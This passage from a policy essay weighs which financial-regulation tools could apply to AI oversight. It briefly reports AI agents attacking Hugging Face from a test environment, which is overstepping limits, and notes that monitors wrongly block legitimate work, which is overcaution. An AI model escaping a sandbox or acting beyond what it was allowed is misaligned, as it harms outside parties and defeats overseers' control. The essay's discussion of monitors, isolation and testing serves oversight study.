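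Mehta describes several other differences between finance and AI. Accountants can check a bank's assets against its debts, but an AI developer has no equivalent record of its systems' abilities. Creditors continually reprice a bank's risk but don't do the same for an AI laboratory. A central bank can lend to banks during a panic, but no institution could undo the spread of an AI system that had escaped human control.

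AI also changes much faster than credit. A lending boom takes years to build, while Mehta thinks AI regulators would have to work in weeks or quarters. METR's assessment of Anthropic took about 11 weeks. Anthropic was progressing at double its earlier pace, so it made as much progress in that time as it once made in 22 weeks. A yearly inspection like the IMF's would often describe models the company had already replaced.

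### Which remedies from finance could work?

Economists got better results from ranking vulnerable countries than from dating their crises. A regulator could do something similar by ranking AI systems according to how much harm they could cause if their safeguards failed. Mehta proposes a measure called Effective Compute-at-Risk:

ECAR = C × A × R

C is the computing power used to train the model, adjusted for efficiency. A is how independently the model can act, and R is how many people and systems it can reach. A and R run from 0 to 1, where 1 is the highest level in the industry.

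This relative scale could hide the kind of build-up that Mehta wants to detect. Suppose a model has a C of 100, an A of 0.8 and an R of 0.5, so its score is 40. If every company then doubles the reach of its models, R and the score stay the same, although the possible damage has grown. Comparisons between countries in 2006 had a similar problem, since credit was high in almost all of them. A fixed scale would avoid this.

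Any model in a sealed test environment also gets a low score, because its reach appears to be close to zero. But OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face from a test. Mehta proposes a minimum value of R for very capable models, and the incident is a good reason to set it high.

#### Buffers that need no forecast

A bank with more capital is safer whatever causes its next loss. For AI, the nearest equivalents to bank capital include isolating models from the internet, restricting the tools they can use, and requiring more independent testing. These measures protect against several dangers without anyone having to predict which will occur. Mehta would make them stricter for models with a high ECAR and looser for small projects.

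Mehta acknowledges that companies would have reason to game the measures that set their buffers. One measure is the number of hours experts have spent trying to break a model, weighted by their independence and access. Mehta suggests a weight of 1 for full access to the model's internal workings and 0.2 for someone who can only send it requests. If a fully independent team spends 80 hours with the lowest level of access, it adds 80 × 0.2, or 16 points. If the company's own staff spend 2,000 hours with full access, and their independence is weighted at 0.3, they add 600. The company could therefore get a good score from its own employees' testing. Mehta would discount hours that repeat earlier work, which would help, but a separate minimum for independent testing would be harder to avoid.

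Banking offers another partial remedy. Under the latest international rules, a bank that uses its own risk model must report risk-weighted assets of at least 72.5 percent of the figure from the standard method. If the standard method gives $100 billion and the bank's model gives $50 billion, the bank must report $72.5 billion. Mehta suggests similar standard tables for scoring AI systems, and would require companies to publish both figures so that outsiders could see the difference.

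#### Examiners with a right to enter

After 2008 the IMF made assessments mandatory for countries with important financial systems, but AI evaluators mostly still need a company's invitation. In September Anthropic committed to having outside evaluators work inside the company. McCandlish presented METR's 11-week assessment, a separate project, as a good illustration of why this would help. He is probably right, because METR learned far more from internal data than it could have from ten days of remote testing. But a company can withdraw its invitation. A legal right of access would prevent companies from ending access this way, and would also apply to companies that never volunteered.

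An examiner of AI needs not only access but also the skill to question a company's assumptions and the freedom to publish an unwelcome conclusion. IMF specialists examined Ireland's financial system in 2006 and still described its outlook as positive. Mehta also warns that a government could use powers of access to spy on companies or punish those out of political favour. Mehta proposes limiting by law how officials use the information, allowing companies to challenge decisions in court, and requiring legislators to renew the powers regularly.

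#### Responses agreed in advance

A company that decides what a warning means only after receiving it will be under pressure to decide that it means little. Mehta proposes written plans that specify who must act and which controls they must tighten. A single threshold is a poor trigger for a drastic response, because the response then depends on whether an estimate is 1.97 or 2.03. Forecasts can also become impossible to get right when people react only to forecasts above a fixed number.

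A gradual scale would work better. Suppose safeguards tightened steadily as the acceleration rose from 1.5 to 2.5 times, just as the countercyclical buffer rises with the credit gap. An estimate of 1.97 would require 47 percent of the additional measures, and one of 2.03 would require 53 percent. The uncertainty would remain, because the confidence interval for Anthropic's index runs from 1.5 to 2.8, and the scale would require none of the additional measures at the low end and all of them at the high end. The company would still need a rule for choosing a figure from that range, and a cautious rule would choose one near the top.

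Such a scale should apply to the whole industry, because then no company falls behind its competitors by obeying it. The countercyclical buffer works this way within each country. But a rule can have little effect if officials may ignore it, as when the United States kept its buffer at zero throughout the 2010s.

#### Protection for people who disagree

Some IMF economists thought that strong dissent could ruin their careers. Employees of an AI company have similar reasons to stay silent, and may also own shares that would lose value if a model were delayed. The secure channels to an outside body that Mehta includes for independent researchers could be extended to these employees. Recording the minority view would also help. METR did this when it disclosed that its staff disagreed about the evidence. According to thezvi in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Ajeya Cotra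 of METR went further than the official review and wrote that Anthropic seemed to have already crossed the threshold.

### Should anyone wait for a signal?

One reading of the financial record is that governments should take precautions against dangerous AI without waiting for a clear signal. The best early models missed most of the months before crises, and the experts who dismissed the danger in 2006 were well informed. AI researchers have been surprised too. According to thezvi, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. If specialists underestimate what is happening inside the companies, a government that waits for them to agree may act too late.

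The cost rule supports this view when the possible loss is very large. A precaution that would prevent damage 1,000 times its cost is worthwhile at any risk above about 0.1 percent. No existing test could show whether the risk from an AI system was 0.05 percent or 1 percent, so a better signal would hardly help with the decision.

The record can also be read as showing that alarms are usually wrong and can be expensive. This applies especially to the automatic monitors that companies now use to stop misuse. Suppose one task in 10,000 is malicious, and a monitor catches 90 percent of those and wrongly stops 1 percent of the rest. Out of a million tasks, it would stop 90 malicious ones and about 10,000 legitimate ones. OpenAI warned customers that Astra's safeguards would sometimes interrupt legitimate work, including defending computers against attack. Anthropic was also trying to make its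 safeguards in Opus 5.5 block fewer harmless requests.

Strict rules could also protect large companies from smaller competitors that can't afford to comply, or push research into places with no rules. Mehta takes seriously the objection that ratios and buffers borrowed from banking might give false assurance because the underlying measurements are so uncertain. Bank capital ratios gave false assurance in 2007.

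The argument from enormous losses is also weaker than it first appears, because a precaution's benefit is only the damage it would prevent. If a pause by one company reduced the chance of a catastrophe by only 1 percent because its rivals carried on, the benefit in the example would fall from 1,000 times the cost to ten times. The pause would then be worthwhile only if the risk of a catastrophe was above about 9 percent. A pause that bound every company might prevent much more damage, but it would also cost more and delay whatever good the models could do.

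The case for acting without a warning signal is therefore strongest for measures that are inexpensive and still work if other companies do nothing, such as properly isolating the computers on which a company tests its models. OpenAI strengthened that isolation only after its agents had broken into Hugging Face, but it could have done so earlier without a forecast. A long halt to development is harder to justify without a warning signal, and would need better evidence about the danger and an agreement that covered the main competitors.
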